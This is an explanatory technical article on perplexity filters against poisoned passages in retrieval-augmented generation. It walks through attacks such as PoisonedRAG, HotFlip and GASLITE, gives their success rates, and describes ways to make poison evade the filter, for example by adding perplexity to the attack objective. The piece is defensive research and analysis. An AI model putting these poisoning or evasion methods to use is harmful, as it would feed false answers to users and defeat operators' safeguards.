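# Perplexity and fluency filters against poisoned passages in retrieval

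## Retrieval, poisoned passages and perplexity

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection and a large language model uses them to answer a question. The passages give the model current and specific information to work from, since its training data stops at some date and it sometimes makes things up. The collection may hold Wikipedia articles, news reports, a company's internal files or web pages, and much of that text comes from people the system's operator doesn't know. Someone who wants the system to give a wrong answer can therefore write a passage for it to find, without changing the model.

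A perplexity filter is one of the simplest defences against poisoned passages. It uses a language model to measure how improbable each passage's text is, and removes those that are too improbable. How well this works depends heavily on how the attacker wrote the passage, which in turn depends on how retrieval works.

### From question to answer

Most research on attacking RAG assumes a dense retriever, a model that turns questions and passages into vectors (long lists of numbers) and fetches the passages whose vectors best match the question's. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, write the match between a question q and a passage p as an inner product:

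$$\text{sim}(q, p) = E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(p)$$

Here E_q encodes questions and E_p encodes passages, though some retrievers use one encoder for both. The system ranks every passage in the collection by this score and keeps the top k, often five.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a system with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" One passage in its Wikipedia collection is about Tim Cook, who became CEO of Apple in 2011, and another names Sam Altman as CEO of OpenAI since 2019. The retriever fetches the Altman passage because it is closer to the question. The system then puts the passage into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the context, and the language model replies "Sam Altman". The model need not have known the answer beforehand, but it also has little means of telling whether the passage is true.

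Production systems usually do a bit more than this. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as cutting documents into chunks before indexing and passing the fetched chunks to a reranker, a second model that compares question and chunk in finer detail and selects which chunks the answering model sees.

### Corpus poisoning and its two conditions

Corpus poisoning means planting passages in a document collection so that the retriever fetches them and they mislead readers or the answering model. Unlike tampering with training data, the attack leaves the retriever and the answering model unchanged. *RAGuard* (2026), a paper on layered defences for RAG, assumes an attacker who can write to the collection but cannot control model weights, prompts or users' questions. Write access is often easy to get. The public can edit Wikipedia, a web crawl picks up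 sites an attacker hosts, and an employee can add a file to a company's private collection. A passage planted by an attacker is a poison passage, and every other passage is a clean passage, even if it is wrong or badly written.

To change an answer, a poisoned passage must meet what Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever must rank the passage among the top k for the attacker's target question, and the passage must then steer the answering model to the attacker's answer.

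A poisoned passage can fairly easily meet one condition and miss the other. Zou and colleagues tested several such attacks on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a text collection drawn from Wikipedia. They planted five passages per question in a system that retrieves five. Copies of the bare question filled all five retrieved places, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Strings of tokens optimised only for retrieval filled 99% of the places and succeeded 1% of the time. Text optimised only to make a model give the false answer never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time.

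Plain false prose, with nothing added to help retrieval, did much better, taking 48% of the places and steering 69% of the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the same sort of prose took 99% of the places and steered every answer. So both conditions always apply, but a passage on the right subject may meet the retrieval condition without added text.

### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

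The PoisonedRAG attack uses a separate piece of text for each of the two conditions. A poison passage P is a retrieval part S followed by an answer part I, written P = S ⊕ I.

The attacker first makes the text I. They give GPT-4 the question and the false answer, and ask for a text of about 30 words that would convince a reader the false answer is right. They then test the text by having a model answer the question with I as its only context. If the model does not give the false answer, they generate another text, up to 50 times. On Natural Questions this took 1.62 queries per passage on average.

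S depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever, so they use the question itself as S, expecting it to be the text most similar to the question. In the white-box setting, they have the retriever's parameters, so they start with the question and swap its tokens to raise the similarity score.

One of the target questions was "When did the Apple iPhone SE come out?" The correct answer is March 31, 2016, and the attacker wanted the system to answer April 15, 2015. The black-box passage repeats the question and then says, "The world of technology marked a significant date on April 15, 2015." The white-box passage opens with "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded" and continues with the same prose.

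The main experiment used 100 target questions, in ten runs of ten. For each question, Zou and colleagues added 5 poisoned passages to the 2,681,468 clean texts of the Natural Questions collection. The retriever was Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, and the answering model was Google's PaLM 2. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. In the black-box setting, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions, or 98% when the researchers read the replies themselves. Without poison, the same system answered 70% of the questions correctly. Black-box success was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, a collection of web documents.

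The white-box attack also succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions with PaLM 2. It did better than copying the question with some other answering models, raising success from 92% to 99% with GPT-3.5, but each passage took about 26 seconds to optimise, while copying takes almost no time. An attacker may therefore lose very little by skipping optimisation, which also avoids the odd-looking opening.

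They also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poison, which matters for any filter that catches some poison passages and misses others. In the black-box setting on Natural Questions, one poison passage steered 48% of answers, two steered 76%, and five steered all of them. A filter that removed four out of five would still leave the attacker in control of about half of the answers.

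The 97% is probably near the top of the range, though. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) re-ran the black-box attack with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, because PaLM 2 was no longer available, and got 62% on Natural Questions. When they added more texts containing the correct answers to the collection, success fell to 11% with a medium-sized addition and 3% with a large one, because true passages now competed for the five places. Nie and colleagues measured 88% with GPT-4o when the system used retrieval alone and 13% when it also chunked and reranked. However, an attack they designed for systems that chunk and rerank still reached 92%.

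PoisonedRAG copies the target question into the poisoned passage, so the attacker has to know the question at least roughly. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, reports that PoisonedRAG is much less effective when the attacker has to guess with a similar question, and that this fails on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG can still do harm, but a filter's benefit depends on how much damage the poisoned passages would have done without it.

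### Three ways a poison passage can read

Whether a perplexity filter catches a poisoned passage depends mainly on how fluently the passage reads, and the attacks so far produce three kinds of text.

Token-optimised passages are entirely gibberish because the attacker swaps tokens one at a time to raise the passage's match with a group of questions, and nothing in the procedure rewards grammar. A passage that Zhong and colleagues made for a group of basketball questions begins "oblast exceed continuity improvement scenes cinematography enhance" and later includes "rookie", "russell" and "bulls". Such a passage can push good results out of the top places, but it gives the answering model no particular information, hence the 1% success rate above.

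Mixed passages combine optimised tokens with fluent prose. PoisonedRAG's white-box passages put the optimised gibberish first. Zhong and colleagues also built passages that began with a fixed, readable sentence of misinformation, and optimised only the tokens after it. One such passage reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of test questions, and ten together did so for 59.6%. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defences at the retrieval stage, includes an attack that spreads the optimised tokens through the document.

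LLM-written poison is ordinary prose composed by a large language model. PoisonedRAG's black-box passages are in this category because a question followed by a short answer paragraph is normal text, like an entry on an FAQ page. Their content is false, but the wording is as fluent as GPT-4 can make it.

### Perplexity by hand

A language model reads a text from left to right and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A perplexity filter looks up the probability that its scoring model gave to the token that actually came. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a token the model expected has an NLL near zero and a surprising one has a large NLL. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL over the N tokens of a text:

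$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the scoring model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, their NLLs are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. The NLLs add up to 5.545 and average 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is also 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step.

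If four tokens each have probability 1/1024, every NLL is 6.931, so the average is also 6.931 and the perplexity is 1,024. Gibberish is roughly like this, because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it.

If we join the two texts and each token keeps its probability, the average NLL over the eight tokens is 4.159 and the perplexity is 64. This is far below the midpoint of 4 and 1,024 because we average logarithms. Enough fluent prose in a mixed passage can therefore hide some of its gibberish.

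A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, so different models give different values. It also doesn't measure whether the text is true. In "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI", a model may assign a slightly lower probability to "OpenAI" if it has learned otherwise, but the sentence can still have low perplexity because it is well formed.

### Counting the errors

A filter needs a cut-off, the score beyond which it flags a passage. The table below lists ten passages, five of them poisoned, with invented perplexities and a cut-off of 100.

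| Passage | Type | Perplexity | Flagged at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-optimised | poison | 2,400 | yes |
| Token-optimised | poison | 1,100 | yes |
| Parts list | clean | 180 | yes |
| Mixed | poison | 120 | yes |
| Forum post | clean | 45 | no |
| News report | clean | 30 | no |
| LLM-written | poison | 25 | no |
| Encyclopaedia entry | clean | 22 | no |
| Licence text | clean | 14 | no |
| LLM-written | poison | 11 | no |

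The detection rate is the share of poison passages that the filter flags, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of clean passages that it flags, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. Moving the cut-off to 200 would stop the filter from flagging the parts list and bring the false positive rate to zero, but the filter would also miss the mixed passage, and the detection rate would drop to 40%. Even a small false positive rate matters in a large collection, because 1% of the Natural Questions collection is about 26,800 clean texts.

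AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate poison from clean text without fixing a cut-off. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. AUC equals the chance that a random poison passage scores higher than a random clean one, so it can be calculated by comparing every pair. Five poison and five clean passages make 25 pairs. The two token-optimised passages each outscore all five clean ones, the mixed passage outscores four, the LLM-written passage scoring 25 outscores two, and the one scoring 11 outscores none. The poison passage therefore scores higher in 16 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

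The single AUC figure combines results that vary widely by type of poisoned passage. The AUC is 1.0 for the token-optimised passages alone, 0.8 for the mixed passage, and 0.2 for the two LLM-written passages. An AUC below 0.5 means that the poison tends to look more fluent than the clean text. A cut-off low enough to catch the LLM-written passage with a perplexity of 11 would also flag every clean passage in the table.

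## Passages optimised token by token, and how well perplexity separates them

Token-optimised passages are the easiest for a perplexity filter to catch because of how attackers make them. Most attacks in the research use some version of HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers by replacing one token at a time. Zhong and colleagues adapted it to retrieval in 2023, and in most later work on corpus poisoning, researchers either use their version or try to outperform it.

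### How HotFlip builds a passage

The attacker starts with a copy of the retriever and a set Q of example questions. They want a single passage a whose vector matches all these questions as well as possible on average:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q_i \in Q} E_q(q_i)^{\top} E_p(a')$$

They can't try every passage. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, work out that 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 can make about 10^135 different passages. HotFlip therefore starts from some existing text, changes one token at a time, and uses the retriever's gradient to guess which changes are worth trying. The gradient at a position is a vector showing how the similarity would change if the token's own vector moved slightly in each direction. To score a candidate token t′ as a replacement for the current token t, the attacker multiplies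 the candidate's vector by that gradient:

$$\text{score}(t') = e_{t'}^{\top} \nabla_{e_t} \text{sim}(q, a)$$

They average this over the questions, and a higher score means the swap should raise the similarity more. One matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary, so this step takes little compute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passage contains "he joined ___ team", the questions are about basketball, and the gradient at the gap is (0.6, −0.2). The vector for "the" is (0.5, 0.5), so it scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The vector for "bulls" is (3, 1), so it scores 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. HotFlip ranks "bulls" above "the", even though "the" is the word that makes the sentence grammatical.

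Zhong and colleagues started each passage from a random text in the collection and fixed its length at 50 tokens. At every step they picked a random position, took the 100 replacements ranked highest by the gradient, computed the true similarity for each on a batch of 64 questions, and used the best one. They computed the true similarity because the gradient is only a rough guide. Su and colleagues found that the gradient's top-ranked replacement was the best one 9% of the time, and that the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 steps per passage, so each position came up about 100 times and very little of the original text is likely to have survived. To make several passages, they grouped questions with similar vectors and optimised one passage for each group.

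The objective includes only similarity, so grammar and word order matter only if they happen to move the passage's vector towards the questions. The vocabulary also includes fragments of words, which HotFlip can put anywhere. For a group of science questions, including one about where in a plant the Calvin cycle takes place, the optimised passage begins "mini comment combe qui attract hosh presbyterian heart". Later it includes "cell", "nervous" and "textbook", which are somewhat related to the subject, and "rdial", which isn't a word. Nearly every token in such a passage has a large NLL.

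Starting from natural text doesn't make the passages much more readable, and it has little effect on the attack's success rate. When Zhong and colleagues started from 50 blank placeholder tokens instead, the success rate of ten passages against one retriever fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

### How often the passages reach the top results

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a question if at least one poison passage appeared among the top 20 results. They optimised the passages on training questions and tested them on held-out questions. The table gives the attack's success rates on Natural Questions.

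| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

Contriever learned from raw text, without questions paired with the right passages. The other four retrievers are supervised, meaning they learned from such pairs, and a single passage reached their top 20 for 0 to 1% of questions. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions against every retriever in the table.

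The 0.5% for the fine-tuned Contriever is doubtful, though. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) repeated the experiment, found 48.4% with one passage, and suggests that the original figure is a typing error. It reproduced most of the other results. Fine-tuning therefore probably gives much less protection against a single passage than the original table indicates.

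The attack failed against BM25, a keyword search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Zhong and colleagues optimised passages directly for BM25 and got texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. None of 50 such passages reached the top 20 for any test question, and neither did any of the passages they had made for Contriever.

Contriever seems to be an unusually easy target. Su and colleagues tested a baseline that draws candidate tokens at random, without using the gradient, and keeps whichever swap helps most. One passage made this way still reached the top 20 for 80% of Natural Questions queries against Contriever, compared with 91% for HotFlip. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attacked nine retrievers and also found Contriever abnormally vulnerable. They warn that earlier work relied on it too heavily, so high attack success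 rates against it are a poor guide to other retrievers.

Su and colleagues also proposed an improved search, Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD). HotFlip takes all its candidates from one random position and can waste steps by returning to positions where no swap helps. AGGD takes a few of the best candidates from every position and, if none of them works, tries the next best. With a single 30-token passage on Natural Questions, AGGD raised success against ANCE from 66% to 81%, but barely changed it for Contriever (91% to 93%) or for DPR trained on Natural Questions (2.0% to 2.2%). These figures aren't comparable with the 1% for ANCE in the table above, because Su and colleagues searched a sample of 10,000 passages instead of the whole collection of 2.7 million, which makes the top 20 much easier to reach.

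AGGD leaves the objective unchanged, so its passages are still gibberish. Su and colleagues themselves describe them as "easily detectable and filterable".

### The GPT-2 test

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without further training to compute the average log-likelihood per token of Wikipedia passages and of ten poison passages made to attack Contriever. This average is the average NLL with its sign reversed, so filtering on it is equivalent to filtering on perplexity. They reported that the scores separated the two groups "almost perfectly".

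The result is plausible given how HotFlip works, and it is the basis for much of the later interest in perplexity filters. But it is a plot of two distributions, with no cut-off, detection rate or false positive rate, and ten passages are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A filter that caught 74% of such passages would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. The ten passages also came from the same procedure and targeted the same retriever, so they probably resemble each other more than passages from different attackers would.

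The clean text is a bigger limitation. Wikipedia passages are edited prose on subjects well covered in language models' training data, so their perplexity is far lower than that of the gibberish. A company's files or a web crawl would include part numbers, tables and badly scanned pages, some of which would score between the two. The test therefore shows that a small model can distinguish HotFlip's output from encyclopaedia text, but not how many legitimate documents a filter would wrongly remove from other collections.

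Zhong and colleagues also noted that an attacker could add a preference for natural language to the objective, which would make the passages harder to separate.

### Later measurements, and passages that blend in

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the filter, and an attacker's response to it, with their own attack, GASLITE. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients, but it replaces several tokens in each round and averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the text to make its estimates more reliable. Each passage begins with a readable malicious statement, followed by 100 optimised tokens. They planted ten passages per topic among MS MARCO's 8.8 million web passages and attacked the E5 retriever. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any clean passage, so the filter flagged no clean text. This cut-off is lenient because a single unusual clean passage can raise it, but the filter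 still worked well against plain GASLITE passages. This is better evidence than the GPT-2 plot because the clean text came from the web and the researchers measured how well the attack still worked after filtering.

Three versions of the attack, each with a different change, kept most of their success after filtering, and their perplexities fell within the range of the clean passages. One added GPT-2's perplexity to the objective, so that a swap had to keep the text probable as well as raise the similarity. Another considered only replacement tokens that GPT-2 ranked in its top 1% for that position. The simplest cut the optimised part from 100 tokens to 10, leaving most of the passage as ordinary prose. The filter's success against token-optimised text therefore depends on the attacker not having planned for it.

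*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar result without including perplexity in the objective. The attacker takes a genuine document and tries to make a useless one that the retriever places in nearly the same position. The attacker first trains a model to turn the retriever's token vectors back into text, which it does with about 99% accuracy. A second, much smaller model then shifts the document's vectors. It is trained to keep them close to the originals while making the decoded words differ from the original words. The output looks statistically more like normal text because the decoder was trained on real passages and predicts each token from a vector that reflects its context.

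They compared this method with HotFlip on six datasets, using up to 100 test questions from each and a recent retriever called SimLM. The scoring model was LLaMA-3.2 1B. For two of the datasets, the table gives the average perplexity of the poison passages and the share of questions for which one of them reached the top ten.

| Dataset | Method | Mean perplexity | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
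| Quora | HotFlip | 59,468.5 | 52.7% |
| Quora | Embedding space | 461.7 | 32.0% |
| Natural Questions | HotFlip | 8,021.7 | 77.3% |
| Natural Questions | Embedding space | 231.2 | 49.0% |

The Quora dataset is a collection of short questions that users posted on the website, averaging about 11 words. Li, Lupart and colleagues plotted the perplexities of its genuine questions alongside those of the poisoned passages. The HotFlip passages had clearly separate perplexities, but those of the passages optimised in embedding space overlapped with the genuine ones. A perplexity of 461.7 would look suspicious in an encyclopaedia, but many genuine Quora questions also score high because very short texts give the scoring model little context to predict from.

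The averages exaggerate the gap somewhat. Perplexity is an exponential, so a few extreme passages can dominate the mean. For example, two passages scoring 100 and 100,000 average 50,050, which describes neither. But the plot supports the same conclusion. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens in a Quora text gave a mean perplexity of 10,265.8, well below HotFlip's.

The embedding-space passages blended in better, but they reached the top ten less often than HotFlip's on all six datasets, although on some of them the difference disappeared in the top 50. The passages are also still nonsense. When Li, Lupart and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the Quora passages answered the user's question, it classified 99.3% of them as not doing so. A filter that measures only probability will therefore leave a useless passage in the collection if a language model doesn't rate it as improbable.

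### How much this kind of passage matters in practice

All these attacks use the retriever's gradients, so the attacker needs either its parameters or passages that transfer from another retriever. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions against its own fine-tuned version, and that passages never transferred between different families of retriever. In the 2025 reproduction, most transfer rates were 0.0%. Su and colleagues measured some higher rates, including 21% from Contriever to the fine-tuned version and 28% from ANCE to Contriever with HotFlip, but no passages made for another retriever transferred to ANCE. Passages made by random swaps transferred about as well in several cases, so some of this transfer probably occurs because Contriever is easy to fool.

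The reproduction also found that HotFlip was weaker against the newer retrievers TAS-B and Dragon+. But the researchers cut the time to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, and showed that the attack still worked on Contriever without example questions. Computing time and knowledge of users' questions are therefore smaller obstacles than they were in 2023, but access to the retriever is still a large one.

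Ben-Tov and Sharif noticed another practical problem for the attacker. HotFlip optimises a list of tokens, but the attacker can only plant text, which the retriever then tokenises again. Fragments like "rdial" may come back as different tokens from the ones HotFlip chose, making the passage a weaker match. In their test on single known questions, they added either HotFlip tokens or copies of the question to a malicious statement. Against Contriever, the HotFlip passages reached the top ten 49% of the time and the passages with copied questions 96% of the time. An attacker who knows the question may do better by copying it, as PoisonedRAG's black-box version does.

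GASLITE avoids this problem by discarding any swap that doesn't survive the conversion to text and back, and its results are a reason to take token optimisation seriously. When the attacker targeted a single known question, a GASLITE passage ranked first every time on all nine retrievers. When the attacker knew only the topic, ten passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, on average, on six of the nine retrievers. Attacks on questions about any topic were much harder, with 100 passages typically reaching the top ten for 5 to 20% of questions.

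Attackers can also often get access to the retriever, because many systems use open models that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested OpenWebUI, a chat application whose default retriever is an open model, with the Harry Potter books as its document collection. They reused ten passages that they had optimised on MS MARCO questions about Harry Potter, each starting with a negative statement about him. For 20 new questions, at least one passage reached the top three results 65% of the time, and 35% of the answers turned negative. Without the optimised tokens, the same statement reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed none of the answers.

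Gibberish passages are a realistic threat to a system that uses a well-known open retriever, and a perplexity filter is a reasonable defence against attackers who reuse published methods unchanged. If the retriever is private, or the system ranks passages by keyword search, the filter would have few such passages to catch.

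## Choosing the language model and the fluency score

Researchers have used different scoring models in the tests so far, so their perplexities aren't on a common scale. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 in their benchmark, and Li, Lupart and colleagues used LLaMA-3.2 1B. Much of the difference comes from the model, and the rest from small choices in the calculation that papers often don't report.

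### Tokens, words and logarithms

Every language model has a tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model can process. A common word is usually one token, while a part number may be five or six. Suppose a model gives a 100-word passage a total NLL of 300, and its tokenizer splits the passage into 120 tokens. The average NLL per token is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2. If a second model gives the passage the same total NLL, and therefore the same probability, but splits it into 150 tokens, the average is 2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4.

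Dividing by the number of words removes this difference, since both models then average an NLL of 3.0 per word, a perplexity of 20.1. But it would make text with many identifiers, such as a list of parts, look much more unusual than a per-token average does. A part number made of six tokens with an NLL of 4 each adds six ordinary values to a per-token average, but a single value of 24 to a per-word average.

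Some papers leave the choice unclear. *EMPRA* (2024), which proposes an attack on search rankings, uses GPT-2 but defines N as the number of words. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* for their defence, RAGuard (not the layered defence of the same name mentioned earlier). GPT-2 gives probabilities for tokens, so "words" may mean tokens in both papers, but someone rebuilding either score would have to guess which to count.

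The formula that Cheng and colleagues call perplexity is also the average NLL, without the exponential. As with Zhong and colleagues' log-likelihoods, this makes no difference to a filter with one cut-off, provided the cut-off is in the same units, but it does matter when a filter subtracts one score from another, as Cheng and colleagues' filter does with the two halves of a passage. Perplexities of 20 and 40 differ by 20, and perplexities of 200 and 400 differ by 200, but the average NLLs differ by 0.69 in both cases.

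The same ambiguity can make a default setting useless. The documentation for OxideShield's *rag poison guard*, a ready-made filter, gives a default maximum "perplexity variance" of 3.0 and advises that multilingual collections may need a higher value. If three chunks of an ordinary document have perplexities of 20, 25 and 30, the variance of those perplexities is 16.7, far above the limit, but the variance of their average NLLs is only 0.03. The limit of 3.0 means little unless the user knows which variance the software calculates and which scoring model it uses.

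### The first token, long passages and short ones

The first token of a passage has no preceding text to predict it from. Some programs skip this token, and others put a start marker before it so that the model can assign it a probability. Suppose the first token has an NLL of 10 and the rest average 3. A ten-token text then has a perplexity of 40.4 with the first token and 20.1 without it. For a 200-token text, the values are 20.8 and 20.1, so the choice mainly affects titles, questions and very short chunks.

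Long passages can exceed what the language model can process at once, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama 2. If the filter drops whatever doesn't fit, an attacker can put unscored text at the end of a long document. Retrievers also have a limit, often 512 tokens, so optimised tokens placed after that point wouldn't help the document's ranking, but misleading text there could still reach the answering model. It is probably safest to score everything the answering model might see.

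Scores also vary more for short passages, because they are averaged over fewer tokens. If token NLLs are independent and have a standard deviation of 3, their average over N tokens has a standard deviation of 3/√N. The table shows the effect on clean text with a true average NLL of 3, which is a perplexity of 20.1.

| Tokens in the passage | Standard deviation of the average NLL | Perplexity within one standard deviation |
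|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 7.8 to 51.9 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 14.9 to 27.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 18.3 to 22.1 |

Scores for long passages vary more than they would if tokens were independent, because one odd subject can make a whole paragraph hard to predict. Short passages also score higher on average, as the Quora questions did, so a single cut-off for all lengths will flag too many short clean passages.

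### Why a cut-off can't move between models

A stronger model usually gives lower perplexities, but not by a constant factor. The table uses invented scores for four passages.

| Passage | Small scoring model | Large scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entry (clean) | 40 | 11 |
| Parts list (clean) | 150 | 40 |
| Mixed (poison) | 260 | 70 |
| Token-optimised (poison) | 6,000 | 2,500 |

A cut-off of 200 separates poison from clean text perfectly with the small model, but it misses the mixed passage with the large model, which would need a cut-off of about 50. Using 50 with the small model would wrongly flag the parts list. Both models rank the passages in the same order here, but two real models often won't.

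When the scoring model changes, an operator can keep the rule for setting the cut-off, such as "flag anything above the 97.5th percentile of a clean sample", but has to recalculate the cut-off itself.

Some published fluency scores can rank attacks within one benchmark but can't be used to set a filter, because they depend on which attacks were compared. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a benchmark of attacks, averages GPT-2 perplexity for each attack, scales the averages across all the attacks compared and subtracts each result from 1. If the scaling divides by the highest average, an attack with an average perplexity of 50 scores 0.5 when the highest average is 100, and 0.995 when it is 10,000.

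Averages of raw perplexity can also be misleading. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a paper on "soft-failure" attacks, used Llama-2-7B to score 495 clean Natural Questions passages and reported a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1. A single passage scoring about 2,300 would be enough to produce that spread. Percentiles or average NLL would better describe a typical passage.

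### RAGuard's comparison of three scoring models

Cheng and colleagues ran their filter with three scoring models: GPT-2, Bloomz-560M and a model they name only as "Facebook-1.3B". They correctly set separate cut-offs for each model, using percentiles of its scores on 1,000 texts drawn from the collection. The table gives the results against PoisonedRAG. The miss rate is the share of poison passages the filter failed to flag.

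| Collection | Error | GPT-2 | Bloomz-560M | Facebook-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Miss rate | 3.8% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| Natural Questions | False positive rate | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| MS MARCO | Miss rate | 7.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| MS MARCO | False positive rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| HotpotQA | Miss rate | 5.9% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| HotpotQA | False positive rate | 9.9% | 8.7% | 6.4% |

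GPT-2 missed the fewest poison passages on all three collections, and Cheng and colleagues credit this to its larger parameter count. But the standard release of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, fewer than either of the other models. Even if they used the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion, size wouldn't explain the order, because the model that did worst, with 1.3 billion, would then be the second largest.

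The 1.3-billion-parameter model may not be a worse scorer than GPT-2. It missed more poisoned passages, but it also flagged the fewest clean ones on every collection. A slightly stricter cut-off might have given it GPT-2's miss rate at a similar false positive rate, and an AUC for each model would have settled this. The evidence against Bloomz is slightly stronger, because it made more of both kinds of error than GPT-2 on Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

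The differences are also small. The attacker planted five passages for each of 100 questions, so there were at most 500 to catch per collection. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 caught about 14 more than the 1.3-billion-parameter model and five or six more than Bloomz. The consistent order across collections suggests that the differences aren't all due to chance. But part of RAGuard's filter measures similarity to the question and doesn't use the scoring model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well each model would work in a plain perplexity filter.

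One row of the comparison also seems to contain a copying error. For jamming attacks, which try to stop the system from answering, the MS MARCO figures for Bloomz and the 1.3-billion-parameter model are identical to those for Natural Questions in every column. The false positive rate for GPT-2 in that row is 9.8%, but it is 3.4% for the same test in Cheng and colleagues' main results.

### Whether a stronger scoring model should help

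A newer model would improve little on GPT-2 for token-optimised passages, which GPT-2 already separated from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. It could help more with unusual clean text. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its training data doesn't include "COVID-19" or the name of any product launched since, so it gives high NLLs to normal sentences about them. A model trained on more recent and more varied data should give lower NLLs to these sentences, as well as to program code and other languages, so the filter should produce fewer false positives.

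LLM-written poison is different because a stronger model also predicts it better. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* scored passages with Llama-2-7B, which is about 56 times the size of the standard GPT-2. The poison's average perplexity on Natural Questions was only 12.2, and the filter's AUC was 0.548. This was a hard test for the filter because Llama-2-7B had also written some of the poison, and a model tends to give high probability to its own output. The test doesn't isolate the effect of size because the passages weren't also scored with a smaller model.

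A better experiment would score the same passages with small and large models from one family, so that the training data and tokenizer stayed nearly the same. Until someone does that on a realistic collection, the best guess is that a stronger scorer reduces false positives somewhat but does little to catch fluent poisoned passages.

Using a less common scoring model may also make the filter harder to evade. Ben-Tov and Sharif made passages that evade the filter by including GPT-2's perplexity in the attack's objective. An attacker who doesn't know the scoring model has to hope that text with low perplexity under GPT-2 also has low perplexity under the filter's model. This is almost certainly true of ordinary prose, but may not be for strained text near the cut-off.

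### Perplexity from a tokenizer

Three papers describe calculating perplexity with a tool that can't produce it. Zou and colleagues report using "the cl100k_base model from OpenAI tiktoken" to test a perplexity filter against PoisonedRAG. Tiktoken is a library of tokenizers, and cl100k_base is an encoding with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It converts text into a list of whole numbers and back, but it has no learned weights and assigns no probabilities, so there is no NLL to average.

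*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), which studies attacks on systems that organise documents into a graph, also calls cl100k_base a model and says its method follows earlier work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *ADMIT* attack targets fact-checking systems that use RAG, correctly call cl100k_base a tokenizer but still say they computed perplexity with it. All three papers conclude that perplexity filters fail, so the mistake affects a good part of the evidence on fluent poisoned passages.

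The released material doesn't show which model computed the perplexity scores. In June 2024, the README for Zou and colleagues' code covered the default settings for the main results, listed other settings as forthcoming and mentioned no perplexity script. Wu and colleagues refer readers to their descriptions of models and set-up, which include retrievers, fact-checkers and text generators but no scoring model.

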